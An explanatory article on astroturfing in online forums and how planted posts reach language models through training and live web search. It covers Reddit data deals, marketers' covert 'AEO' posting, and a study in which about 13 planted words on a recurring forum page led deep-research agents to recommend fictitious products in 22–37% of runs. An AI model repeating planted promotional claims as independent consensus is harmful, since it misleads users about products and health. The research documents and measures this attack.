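# Fake Consensus on Online Forums and What Language Models Come to Say and Believe

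## How forum posts reach a language model

Fake consensus on an online forum is the appearance that many independent people agree, when one organiser or a small group wrote or paid for the posts. Businesses, political campaigns and governments have used it for years to influence human readers. The same posts now also reach language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products. Developers train models on forum text, and many products search forums while answering a question. A planted comment can therefore affect what a chatbot tells somebody who has never visited the forum.

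Forum text can mislead a model even when no one is organising the posts. In May 2024, Google opened AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Soon afterwards, a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza" produced a summary that suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into the sauce. Digital Trends traced the advice to a plainly joking comment posted 11 years earlier on Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion boards called subreddits.

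Google conceded in *AI Overviews*, its explanation of the episode, that some summaries had drawn on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". It said the model behind AI Overviews works with Google's ranking systems rather than relying only on what it learned in training, and is built to show only information that top web results back up. A single joke on a high-ranking page was evidently enough to meet that requirement. Google responded by limiting satire and restricting the use of forum posts and similar material where they might produce misleading advice.

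The person who posted the joke was not trying to influence Google and could not have foreseen AI Overviews. The case shows that an AI Overview can present a single comment as a recommendation, even when the comment was written for another purpose. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, or how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

### Astroturfing, coordination and honest agreement

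Astroturfing is organised or paid posting made to look like the independent opinions of ordinary people. The name is a play on "grassroots", since AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass. A firm is astroturfing if it pays twenty people to praise its mattress in a thread about back pain, or has one employee do it from twenty accounts. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term that Facebook popularised, means accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Most organised astroturfing is also coordinated inauthentic behaviour. However, a freelancer who takes money for one glowing comment is only astroturfing, because no accounts are acting together, and a ring of accounts that only casts votes is not astroturfing, because it doesn't voice an opinion.

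Neither term covers open marketing or agreement among real people. When a company replies to complaints under its own name, readers know whose interest it serves and can discount what it writes. If forty owners of a dishwasher each find it quiet and say so, their posts will be repetitive but honest.

Neither definition requires the posts to be false, and the mattress may be excellent. The organiser fakes the independence of the reports, so a reader who thinks she has heard from twenty satisfied buyers has heard from one interested party. This also makes the practice hard to recognise from wording alone, because a paid comment can match a sincere one word for word. Telling them apart requires facts about who wrote them, which readers and models usually don't have.

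Both practices rely on user-generated content (UGC), which is text that members of the public can add to a site, such as forum posts, comments and wiki edits. The new motive is to influence what chatbots say. Marketers already plant posts disguised as genuine opinion so that ChatGPT and Gemini will repeat them, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*.

### Two routes into an answer

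A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting those numbers. Developers assemble a very large body of text, the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions the training procedure shifts the weights slightly, so that the tokens that really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, pretraining lowers the quantity

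L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over the whole corpus. A sentence that occurs a hundred times contributes a hundred sets of terms to that sum, whether a hundred people wrote it or one person with a hundred accounts did. No term records who the author was or whether the sentence is true. Developers usually strip out many exact copies first, but that step leaves in people who used their own words, along with posters who pretended to be such people. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. For most products the weights then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

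Retrieval fetches documents while the system is answering and places them next to the user's question in the text the model reads, without changing the model's weights. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an older form of retrieval that typically draws on a fixed collection whose sources the operator knows and few people can edit. Chatbots that search the live web lack this protection, as do deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a cited report from the results.

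Suppose someone posts two sentences recommending a particular dehumidifier in a thread about damp flats. The comment can enter a training corpus only if a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) copies it or the model's developer licenses a data feed that includes it. The developer's filters may then remove it. If they keep it, training on its forty or so tokens, among trillions of others, changes the model's weights by a minute amount. The finished model reaches the public months after the comment was collected. Moderators may have deleted the comment from the forum by then, but that changes neither the copy in the corpus nor the weights.

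For retrieval, the comment only has to stay on its page until somebody asks a chatbot about damp. The system turns the question into one or more searches, and a search engine returns a list of pages that may include the thread. The model then receives either the short snippet shown with the search result or a longer stretch of the page. A comment far down a long thread may not be included, and the model may ignore it even if it is. A comment that gets through all these steps can reach a chatbot's answer within hours or days. The Next Web reported that the head of one marketing agency said she had got clients' posts into ChatGPT within a day, and that Reddit later removed some of them. She sells this service, so her claim is weak evidence of how often it works, but nothing about how retrieval works makes that speed implausible. Searches can return old comments as well as new ones, as the glue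 joke showed. Deleting the comment does help here, because later searches cannot return it once it is gone from both the page and the search engine's stored copy.

Votes are a third, smaller route by which forums influence language models, since developers have sometimes used a comment's score as a training label for which replies people prefer.

Some figures show how much the search route relies on forums. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions across 11 topic groups to three openly available deep-research systems, and found that platforms for user-generated content (UGC) supplied 17–23% of the web addresses the systems retrieved. In Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, 12.1% of citations pointed to such platforms. They also cite an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and the search product Perplexity.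 Much less is known about pretraining, because the leading developers seldom publish what their corpora contain.

### Why developers want forum text

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no official answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) gives examples of what people go to online communities to learn, such as what a diagnosis feels like from week to week or whether a financial decision worked out for somebody in similar circumstances. Manufacturers' pages and encyclopedias do not contain this. In *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, Google gave a similar reason for wanting Reddit's content, observing that people increasingly use its search engine to find product recommendations and travel advice on the site.

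The form of the text also matters, because a forum thread is close to what a developer wants a chatbot to do. Someone asks a question in everyday language, and several people answer it, correct one another and add conditions. Forums also cover small subjects. A city's subreddit may hold the only recent discussion of which local restaurants are good, and a hobby board may have the only comparison of two obscure tools. A planted post on such a subject therefore has little competition. Search specialists call a topic with little reliable material a data void. Google used the term to explain another odd summary from May 2024, which answered the question of how many rocks a person should eat. Hardly any web page had treated the question seriously, and the summary linked to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

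Forum text loses some of what makes it valuable when an AI tool summarises it. Goyal and colleagues audited Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search tool, by submitting 10,000 questions three times each, drawn from posts in 20 advice and support communities. Within the threads it retrieved, the tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was more likely to pick up formal, directive language than accounts of personal experience, and its rewriting then sharply reduced first-person wording. "I had this one for two winters and the tank cracked" might become a general remark about durability. Someone reading the original thread can see that the commenter's account is three days old, or that a reply calls the comment an advert. The summary replaces the commenters with a single narrator, and Goyal and colleagues warn that it can make a divided discussion look like a coherent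 consensus. Their audit covers one product on one platform, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

### Reddit's licensing deals

For two decades almost anyone could read Reddit without an account, and companies could copy it in bulk. In February 2024 Google announced a deal giving it access to Reddit's Data API, which lets programs request posts in a structured form and in real time. Google wrote that this would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" the content, so the deal covers both retrieval and training. The data also includes "enhanced signals" for understanding Reddit content, which Google did not list. Google added that the deal did not change its use of pages that anyone can crawl.

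Google's announcement gave no price. Reuters reported $60 million a year, and 404 Media repeated that figure in its report on the filing Reddit made before going public. In the filing, Reddit valued the data-licensing contracts it had already signed at at least $203 million over two to three years. A few months later, 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* linked the deal to the pizza answer in its headline, which names the Reddit user who wrote the glue joke. The connection is loose, because Google said the summary used ordinary search results and the joke had been public for 11 years, so no licence was necessary.

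OpenAI followed with its own Reddit deal on 16 May 2024. According to the companies' joint statement (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI gets access to the same Data API so that its tools can "better understand and showcase Reddit content, especially on recent topics". This describes retrieval, and the companies don't mention training models on the posts. However, Fortune (2024), reporting the deal, described OpenAI's partnerships with media companies in general as serving both retrieval and training. OpenAI also disclosed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, owned shares in Reddit, and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations.

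Reddit has been restricting free access to its content. From about 25 June 2024, it used its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may copy, to ask all crawlers to stay out. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that Google's tools appeared to receive a different version of the file, and thought the licensing deal was the likely reason, though nobody had confirmed it. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Reddit announced plans to retire its RSS feeds in November and end access to its older public data interface in March 2027, while leaving existing agreements in place. Later that month Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, outlined a plan to require a login for most content, again to deter scraping, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026).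 Tests were to begin in selected markets outside the United States, with no date set for other users.

The future of the licences is less certain than it looked in 2024. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports in July that Reddit would let the Google agreement run out, but it is unclear whether it will. Reddit's next quarterly results included no new licensing deals, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Huffman still intends to sell licences, according to a report from the technology site The Verge, relayed in Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026).

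All these measures restrict who can read Reddit in bulk but do much less to restrict who can post there. Huffman said that Reddit does not need to know who a logged-in user is, and would rather not. A planted comment that moderators and spam filters miss will reach a licensed buyer in the same feed as honest comments.

### When a claim counts as a model's belief

Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently asserts the claim or relies on it across differently worded questions and tasks. The word implies nothing about inner experience. A model that believes a certain dehumidifier is the quietest on sale will name it when a user asks which is quietest, include it on a shopping list for a light sleeper, and tend to object when a user says the machine is noisy. One favourable sentence about the dehumidifier in a single conversation is not enough to count as belief.

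A forum post can reach a model as a retrieved page, which changes the text in the model's context, or through training, which changes its weights. To find out which route produced an answer about dehumidifiers, a tester can ask the question with the forum thread in context, then open a new conversation, turn search off, and ask again in several different ways. If the recommendation disappears, it came from the page. If it keeps appearing, it is at least partly stored in the weights, and deleting the thread will not remove it.

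When a model repeats a claim while search is running, the repetition is much weaker evidence of what the model would say on its own, as the glue episode shows. After Google had made its corrections, a former employee, Colin McMillen, found AI Overviews giving the glue advice again. Android Authority reported that this time the summary drew on news articles about the original mistake. The advice survived Google's corrections because new pages now contained it, and neither answer shows what the underlying model would have said about glue without a page to read.

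## Paid and coordinated posting aimed at chatbots

Generative engine optimisation (GEO), also called answer engine optimisation (AEO), is the marketing practice of shaping online content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. Much of this is open and harmless, as when a manufacturer rewrites its own product pages so that a chatbot can quote them accurately. Forum moderators and marketers themselves have provided fairly good evidence that some companies also do it covertly. The evidence is much weaker on who paid for a particular post or whether it changed a chatbot's answer.

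### Peptide sellers on r/biohackers

The subreddit r/biohackers is a large, long-running forum about supplements, experimental drugs and other ways people try to improve their bodies. In late May 2026, its volunteer moderators stopped accepting standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and the forum's users mostly inject them. Some are approved medicines, such as the GLP-1 drugs used for weight loss. Others, which sellers promote for muscle growth or anti-ageing, have had no formal trials in humans.

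The moderators announced that "companies are using us for AEO", and that a surge in AI use and in interest in peptides had also lowered the quality of posts on the forum. One of them described the tactics to the technology site 404 Media in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 3 June 2026). The moderator was fairly relaxed about people recommending a brand they liked, since that kind of marketing has always existed.

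Threads started specifically to host product mentions were more worrying. According to PPC Land (2026), an account would post a vague, provocative question, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation, and get many replies because nearly everyone on r/biohackers has an opinion about it. The moderator believed that language models are more likely to pick up busy threads, and that agencies study which ones get picked up. Brands then placed mentions of their products among the sincere replies, where the mentions looked like part of the conversation.

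The accounts also looked ordinary. Their operators had "warmed them up" by posting on unrelated subjects for a while, so that each account had a plausible history before it posted a promotional comment. Some campaigns paid real people to post. Moderators told 404 Media that they had come to rely on pattern recognition and worried about punishing innocent users, a risk TechSpot also emphasised.

After trying many of Reddit's own tools, the moderators confined both subjects to weekly "megathreads", which collect all discussion of a topic in a single thread. This takes away the planted question's main advantage, a separate page whose title a search engine can match to a query, but it doesn't affect older threads. The moderators were concerned about physical injury as well as spam, because teenagers had been asking on the forum how to grow a few inches taller while vendors tried to sell them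 peptides. Reddit responded that its safety staff and automated tools remove such content "at massive scale".

Articles by PPC Land and TechSpot, and Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026), all drew on 404 Media's interview, so they all report the testimony of one team of moderators. The testimony is useful because moderators read thousands of posts and can inspect the accounts behind them. But they can't see who pays the account holders or which threads a chatbot retrieves, and their explanation of how models choose threads is a guess.

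### Reports from other forums and from marketers

Moderators elsewhere have independently described similar activity. In August 2026, The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* described an account on r/SkincareAddiction, a subreddit with more than a million weekly visitors, that kept praising one brand of skin spray, sometimes in threads about unrelated products. After a member warned the others, a moderator took action against the account and set a filter to hold any post naming the brand for review. The manufacturer did not answer The Verge's questions, so it is unclear whether the company, a marketing firm or an automated spammer was responsible.

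Maya Adivi, who moderates the forum, said that covert promotion used to be recognizable by tracking links or before-and-after photographs copied from a product listing. Now it often begins with an open-ended question, worded much as a person would ask a chatbot, followed by a run of comments naming products. She also learned that a marketing agency was boasting that it had "hijacked" the subreddit for a Korean beauty brand. She deleted the thread and added the brand to her filter.

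Dan, a moderator of the weight-loss forum r/loseit, looks for posters who name products too precisely. He said that someone who has just bought a smartwatch may not mention the make at all, whereas an advertiser uses the exact product name and always praises it. Moderators of the music forum r/indieheads found four accounts in a week that they believe belonged to record labels. They contacted one of the labels, then set up a verification scheme so that labels could take part under their own names, and dozens have joined.

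The Verge could not tell whether those labels wanted to reach chatbots or only fans. The motive is unclear in most of these cases, because a planted comment also influences people who read the forum, and a company may want both.

Marketers have been more explicit about targeting chatbots. The agency head who said she had got clients' posts into ChatGPT within a day told Bloomberg in July 2026 that some clients in niche industries had gained citations by creating and moderating their own subreddits (The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026). Moderating a subreddit lets a brand control which comments stay up. She accepted that Reddit was now more likely to suspend such accounts. Her answer was to keep posting, so that chatbots have something new to cite whenever Reddit takes something down.

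One experiment gives some independent support for the speed she described. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The tools did not pick up most of the researchers' other topics.

The practice extends to wikis. *Marketers Are Hoping Brand Mentions on Reddit Will Influence Chatbots*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, describes two odd references to a coffee company in the Wikipedia article on the coffee writer James Hoffmann. The revision history showed that an employee of a search-marketing firm had added them. Wikipedia editors had deleted a separate page the employee created for the company, but the two mentions survived. Outsiders can seldom trace a Reddit comment to a marketer in this way.

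### What a planted mention costs

Advertised prices are low. Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* reproduces one seller's list from September 2026, which offers a single Reddit comment for $9.99 and a hundred for $699.99, or about $7 each. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* found an agency selling a fuller service from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or $25 to $71 a mention if the starting price covers that whole range. These are asking prices, and they don't indicate how many comments anybody buys or how many stay up.

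Much of the price is for the account itself. Moderators and spam filters treat new accounts as suspect, so sellers advertise "aged" accounts with months or years of history, and some say they spend weeks preparing an account before using it to mention any brand. Real users who are paid to post are even harder to catch, because most of their posts are sincere.

Fake posts have become very cheap to write. As early as 2024, 404 Media reported on a service that wrote replies with AI and posted them from a pool of accounts. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service's founder used as examples. Customers can also buy votes to move a comment up the page. Prominent comments are more likely to reach a model, as Goyal and colleagues found with Reddit Answers. Reddit reports about two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*.

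Paid posting appeals to sellers in large part because one thread can serve many questions. Suppose a seller of dehumidifiers plants twenty comments in a busy thread about damp flats, at $7 each. A chatbot may later find that thread when one person asks about mould in a bedroom, another about drying laundry indoors, and a third about a quiet machine for a nursery. If the thread contributed to 2,000 answers over a year, the $140 spent would come to 7 cents an answer, whereas an advertiser normally pays again for each new view or click. Some search specialists told The Verge that the comments don't need a link because mentioning the brand is enough. Leaving out the link also gives a spam filter less to look for.

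Money spent on such campaigns can also be lost suddenly. OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking how often chatbots cite a company, built four subreddits for a 60-day experiment and added artificial engagement to them. Together they had 240 posts and 1,485 subscribers, and by the company's count they earned 474 citations in AI answers. Reddit then removed all four for content manipulation, even though OtterlyAI moderated them (Tousseyn, 2026, *Reddit GEO in 2026*). The case is unusual because the organiser admits what it did, but the citation count is its own and doesn't show whether the subreddits changed the answer any reader received.

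AI companies can also change the market. Mobilo's *Marketers put 24% of search budget into AI visibility* (2026) cites a tracking firm's figures showing that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from an average of 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August 2026 to 0.52% between 14 and 17 August. The firm called the finding provisional, and the second period covers only four days. OpenAI denied targeting anyone. If the drop was real, Reddit comments bought shortly before it to influence ChatGPT's answers lost most of their value within a couple of weeks.

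### Concentrated praise without proof of payment

Vijeh's article mainly tries to find paid posting in public data, and it shows how hard that is. Vijeh, a knife enthusiast who runs a website for collectors, gathered 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits as a personal project and used a small language model to pick out the brand names. He then scored the 987 accounts with at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, with extra weight for naming the same one repeatedly, and took the top 5% (49 accounts).

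Vijeh tested whether those accounts turned up unusually often in threads where somebody was deciding what to buy. To see what chance would produce, Vijeh kept every brand mention in its place and shuffled the authors' names among them 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, the 49 accounts wrote an average of 7.9% of the brand mentions in buying threads, compared with 11.3% in the real data. That is about 50 more mentions than expected, out of 1,471. For one brand, their share was 31%, against an expected 8%.

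Either a group of paid posters or a few devoted owners of one make of chef's knife would leave this pattern. To tell these apart, Vijeh looked at the accounts' full histories. The accounts were about 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 subreddits, no different from a comparison group. This is some evidence against paid posting, but sellers advertise accounts with long and varied histories precisely because they pass this sort of check. He concluded that the data showed concentration but could not show who had paid.

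The result also depended on when he collected the comments. An earlier version of the data, with 21,673 comments, showed no effect because he had saved many threads before most of the recommendations arrived. Others can recompute the figures for buying threads from his published data, but not the comparison of account histories, because he withheld the usernames.

### A government contract that names chatbots

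Covert marketers seldom publish their contracts, but the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires agents of foreign governments in the United States to disclose theirs, and one disclosed contract was meant to influence chatbots. Sludge (2026) reported that in August 2025 Israel's foreign ministry, through the public relations company Havas Media, hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. Responsible Statecraft quoted the filing as calling for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed this aim when the Washington Examiner asked him about it for *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

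This campaign uses websites, and reporters have not linked it to forum posts. The Washington Examiner counted at least 11 sites, each with its own apparent identity, including a law blog, two fact-checking sites and a supposed research platform. All of them carry a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel", and the notice appears in the copy of one site's text that Clock Tower X (2026) filed with the Department of Justice in February. Parscale argued that the filings make the work transparent, and that he was correcting false claims by Iran. Few people see the notice at the foot of the page, since most of the sites draw only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

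Most reports give the value of the whole contract, and chatbots are only part of it. Sludge reported an original budget of $6 million, which rose to $9 million in December 2025. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, a total of $31.5 million, while Drop Site News gives a total of $46.5 million. The original agreement also covered social media, podcasts and broadcasting, with a target of 50 million impressions a month. The June filing describes the payments as digital advertising for a campaign against antisemitism and does not mention chatbots, so it does not show how much of the money went toward influencing them.

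Tests of whether chatbots cite the sites have been small. The Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite them and could not. Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", with one of Parscale's sites as the top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the sites. The two outlets' findings are compatible because they reported on different products. A citation does not show influence, since Perplexity might have given the same answer from other sources.

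### The law on undisclosed paid posts

In the United States, somebody who is paid to praise a product generally has to disclose the payment. The Endorsement Guides from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, call for clear disclosure of any "material connection", such as a payment, a job or a free sample, that readers wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement. A paid comment in a skincare thread therefore needs a disclosure even if the commenter loves the product.

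The FTC added a stricter rule that took effect in October 2024. It bars businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product, and knowing violations can bring penalties of more than $50,000 each. The rule defines a "consumer review" as one published on a site or platform devoted at least partly to such evaluations, so a seller could argue that a general forum doesn't count. "Testimonial" is defined more broadly and covers promotional messages that consumers are likely to mistake for a customer's own opinion, which describes most planted comments. The rule also bans buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and likes, where they can mislead people for a commercial purpose. Bought upvotes look similar, but the rule does not list them.

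Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews outright since April 2025, along with reviews that hide a payment or other incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to pose as consumers and, since May 2022, to submit or commission false reviews and endorsements.

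Enforcement has so far concentrated on conventional reviews. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches of its 2024 rule. The same month it withdrew an earlier order against an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews in bulk. In 2025 Google and Amazon gave the British authority undertakings to do more about fake reviews on their sites.

None of these laws exempts posts written for chatbots. They cover practices that are likely to mislead consumers, and people can still read a Reddit comment aimed at a chatbot. The laws are harder to apply to a page that almost nobody visits. A regulator could argue that the deception happens when a chatbot repeats the claim to a shopper without saying who paid for it, and that the advertiser intended this, but the rules were not written with this situation in mind.

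Consumer law mostly doesn't cover political persuasion. The Foreign Agents Registration Act does require agents to label the material they distribute, and Clock Tower X's websites have a label. But because that duty falls on the agent, a chatbot can repeat an argument from one of the sites without the label.

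## How planted comments enter answers through live search

Marketers who plant a comment can't see how often a chatbot's searches return it, or what the answer would have been without it. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who produced some of the earlier figures on how much deep-research agents use forums, measured both in a simulation. They asked agents the same questions with and without a planted recommendation, and posted nothing on any real site.

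### Why differently worded questions reach the same pages

Different questions about a subject tend to lead an agent to the same forum threads, so someone planting comments has less need to predict how people will word their questions or what the agent will search for. The agent turns each question into several short searches that keep its main terms. These searches vary from run to run and outsiders can't see them, but a search engine returns only the top few pages for each. On a subject such as cancelling a broadband contract, a limited number of pages deal with the problem directly, and some of them are busy forum threads.

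Zhang and colleagues measured this with a page's recurrence, which is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves that page. For a page u and a set Q of related questions,

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

where the sum runs over every question q in Q, R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for q, and the bracket counts as 1 if u is among them and 0 if it isn't. OmniThink, one of the three openly available agents in the study, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 1. The agent reads only the text on a video's page, such as the title and description.

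The researchers started with 230 questions on subjects where people often use forum advice and where manipulation could do harm. A language model reworded each question ten times, and the researchers drew a sample of 176 questions in 11 topic groups. The sample therefore overrepresents these subjects compared with the full range of questions people ask.

Each agent found at least one recurring page of user-generated content in at least 10 of the 11 groups, but the number of pages varied widely. The agent STORM, which retrieved about 28 pages per question, found 48 such pages for cancelling the American broadband service Xfinity. It found only one for weight-loss supplements, where health websites probably take most of the top search results. STORM and a related agent, Co-STORM, shared 37 recurring pages, so one planted comment could reach users of both. But all three agents used the same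 search service, and products that use different search engines may overlap less.

### Thirteen words on one page

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that had come up most often in earlier, unaltered runs. They then placed their own software between the agent and its search results. The software added a short promotional text to the end of what the search had returned, but only when the agent retrieved the chosen page. The text always promoted something that doesn't exist, so a report that named it could only have got the name from the text. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrote all the reports.

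In the main test, the software added about 13 words of planted text to the search snippet, which usually has about 25 words. Reddit blocks the simple page requests these agents make, so they normally receive only a snippet of a Reddit thread.

One question was about the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. Without planted text, Co-STORM's report recommended real places. The researchers then attached a 12-word endorsement of a fictitious restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the snippet for a thread on the subreddit r/austinfood. The new report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" for authentic Mexican food and cited the thread.

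To see how often this happens, it helps to separate two events. Let E be exposure, meaning that the agent retrieves the altered page and receives the planted text, and let M be a mention of the promoted thing in the final report. In general,

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E] + Pr[not E] × Pr[M given not E]

Because the promoted things were fictitious, no report mentioned one without exposure. The second term is therefore zero, which leaves

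Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E]

The results for one altered page were:

| Agent | Exposure rate | Mention rate given exposure | Overall mention rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

STORM received the planted text in 76.2% of runs and named the fictitious thing in 48.6% of those, or about 37% of all runs. The paper's abstract describes the middle column's range of 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the detailed results it is the share of exposed runs in which the report names the promoted thing. The mention rate across all runs, 22–37%, better indicates what someone would gain by planting a comment.

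For a real product, the second term wouldn't be zero. If a dehumidifier already appeared in a fifth of answers, a tester would have to account for those answers before attributing any mentions to a planted comment.

Planting text on more pages mostly raised exposure. With three altered pages per topic, the overall mention rate rose to 33–46%. Altering every retrieved page from one subreddit, or from a similar section of another site, raised STORM's overall mention rate to 51%. It also raised OmniThink's exposure rate to 86%, but OmniThink's overall mention rate fell slightly, to 20%, because the system used planted text less often when it received it.

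### Text length, full threads and the agent's design

The researchers tested different lengths of planted text on the Xfinity questions. At about 8 words, the mention rate given exposure was 15–43%, depending on the agent. At about 21 words, it was 100% for Co-STORM, 89% for STORM and 50% for OmniThink, and lengthening the text to about 131 words did not raise it further. Co-STORM's rate at 13 words was 72% in this test but 41% in the main test for the same topic and length, so differences of that size between single topics or lengths may mean little.

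In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, offered an explanation for why so few words are enough. He said a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be particularly convincing to a language model if it closely resembles the question. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance, because the planted texts varied in length and the researchers never compared text that resembled the question with text that didn't. They could also see 80% of the topic's questions when they wrote each text.

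Thirteen added words stand out easily in a snippet because they make up about a third of what the agent reads from that page. In a second test, the researchers gave the agents entire Reddit threads from an archive, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words of planted text to the end of three threads per topic. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. When exposed to the planted text, Co-STORM still mentioned the promoted thing in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Across all reports, mention rates were 18–31%.

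The agents ranked in the same order as when they read snippets and were exposed to one altered page, and their designs explain much of this. Co-STORM puts every snippet it retrieves into its working notes, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run, although only about half of those reports named the promoted item. STORM questions its sources from several simulated points of view, not all of which pick up the planted text. OmniThink cuts pages into pieces and passes on the three closest in meaning to the section it is writing. This keeps out some planted text, but a planted recommendation can be relevant enough to be selected.

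The mention rate given exposure also varied by topic. It was between 45% and 100% for questions seeking an alternative to a roadside assistance company, and between 0% and 30% for cryptocurrency questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown breakdown service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, whereas the model may be more likely to discount an unknown coin. The vacuum-cleaner question produced few mentions (14% for Co-STORM and 18% for STORM), perhaps because it names two products and leaves little room for a third. Most topics had only 11 questions, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

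### A supplement that doesn't exist

After moderators of r/biohackers described companies using their forum to reach chatbots, the researchers ran another test, on supplements. They collected posts from related subreddits in which people were deciding whether to take something, and kept those about substances with little good evidence behind them, including several peptides. They turned the posts into 460 questions and put them to Co-STORM. The planted snippet text promoted a compound the researchers had made up.

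Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%). It named the compound in 46 reports, which is 46.5% of the runs that received the text and 10% of all questions. The first rate is close to the 50.6% in the main test. The overall rate is much lower than in the main test because fewer runs received the text. These questions covered many substances and personal circumstances, so they led back to the same page less often.

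A mention can be weaker than a recommendation. In the paper's printed example, the planted text described one supposed user's switch to the invented compound. The agent's report gave a figure of 19% for users who had found the original drug less effective, and added that "some" of them had switched to alternatives such as the invented one. The agent had presented one planted account as the experience of several people and attached it to a real statistic about a different group.

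### How far the simulation applies to real products

A comment posted on a real forum has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it. Moderators or spam filters would remove some, and the researchers didn't test how many would last. They also used a snapshot of search results, and rankings change over time. The live test that Southern reported, which used invented topics, shows that new text sometimes gets through.

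The snippet test gave the attacker a further advantage by putting the planted words into the snippet whenever the page came up. A real search engine chooses which words to show and would often leave out a comment near the bottom of a long thread. The full-thread test avoids this problem, so its lower rates are probably more realistic. The researchers also picked their pages by watching the agents' own searches, while an outsider would have to work from ordinary search results. They were cautious in other respects, always putting the text at the end and never simulating votes, which could have moved it up the thread.

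GPT-4o-mini was an old, small model when the paper came out. Newer models may be less likely to repeat a lone recommendation, but the experiment can't show whether they are. The researchers also couldn't alter what commercial agents retrieve, because the searches run on the companies' servers, so they could only count the sources those agents cited. In OpenAI Deep Research's reports, only 3 of 748 citations (0.4%) pointed to user-generated content, compared with the 12.1% already noted for Gemini Deep Research. Gemini also cited the same pages repeatedly, including 19 citations of one video about cancelling Xfinity.

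Gemini's figures suggest that planted text could reach its reports, though they don't show how Gemini would treat it. OpenAI's figure is reassuring about what its agent cites, but it is weaker evidence about what the agent reads, because an agent can draw on a page without citing it.

### How often assistants cite forums

Other measurements also vary widely between products. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, sorted citations by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish on the cited site. Their "low-barrier" group includes social media, personal blogs and any website whose owner can post freely, as well as forums. In September 2025 they asked three models with web search about the policies of political parties in the United States and Japan. Low-barrier sites supplied 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American parties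 and 19.9% on Japanese ones, compared with 7.2% of OpenAI's GPT-5's citations on Japanese parties.

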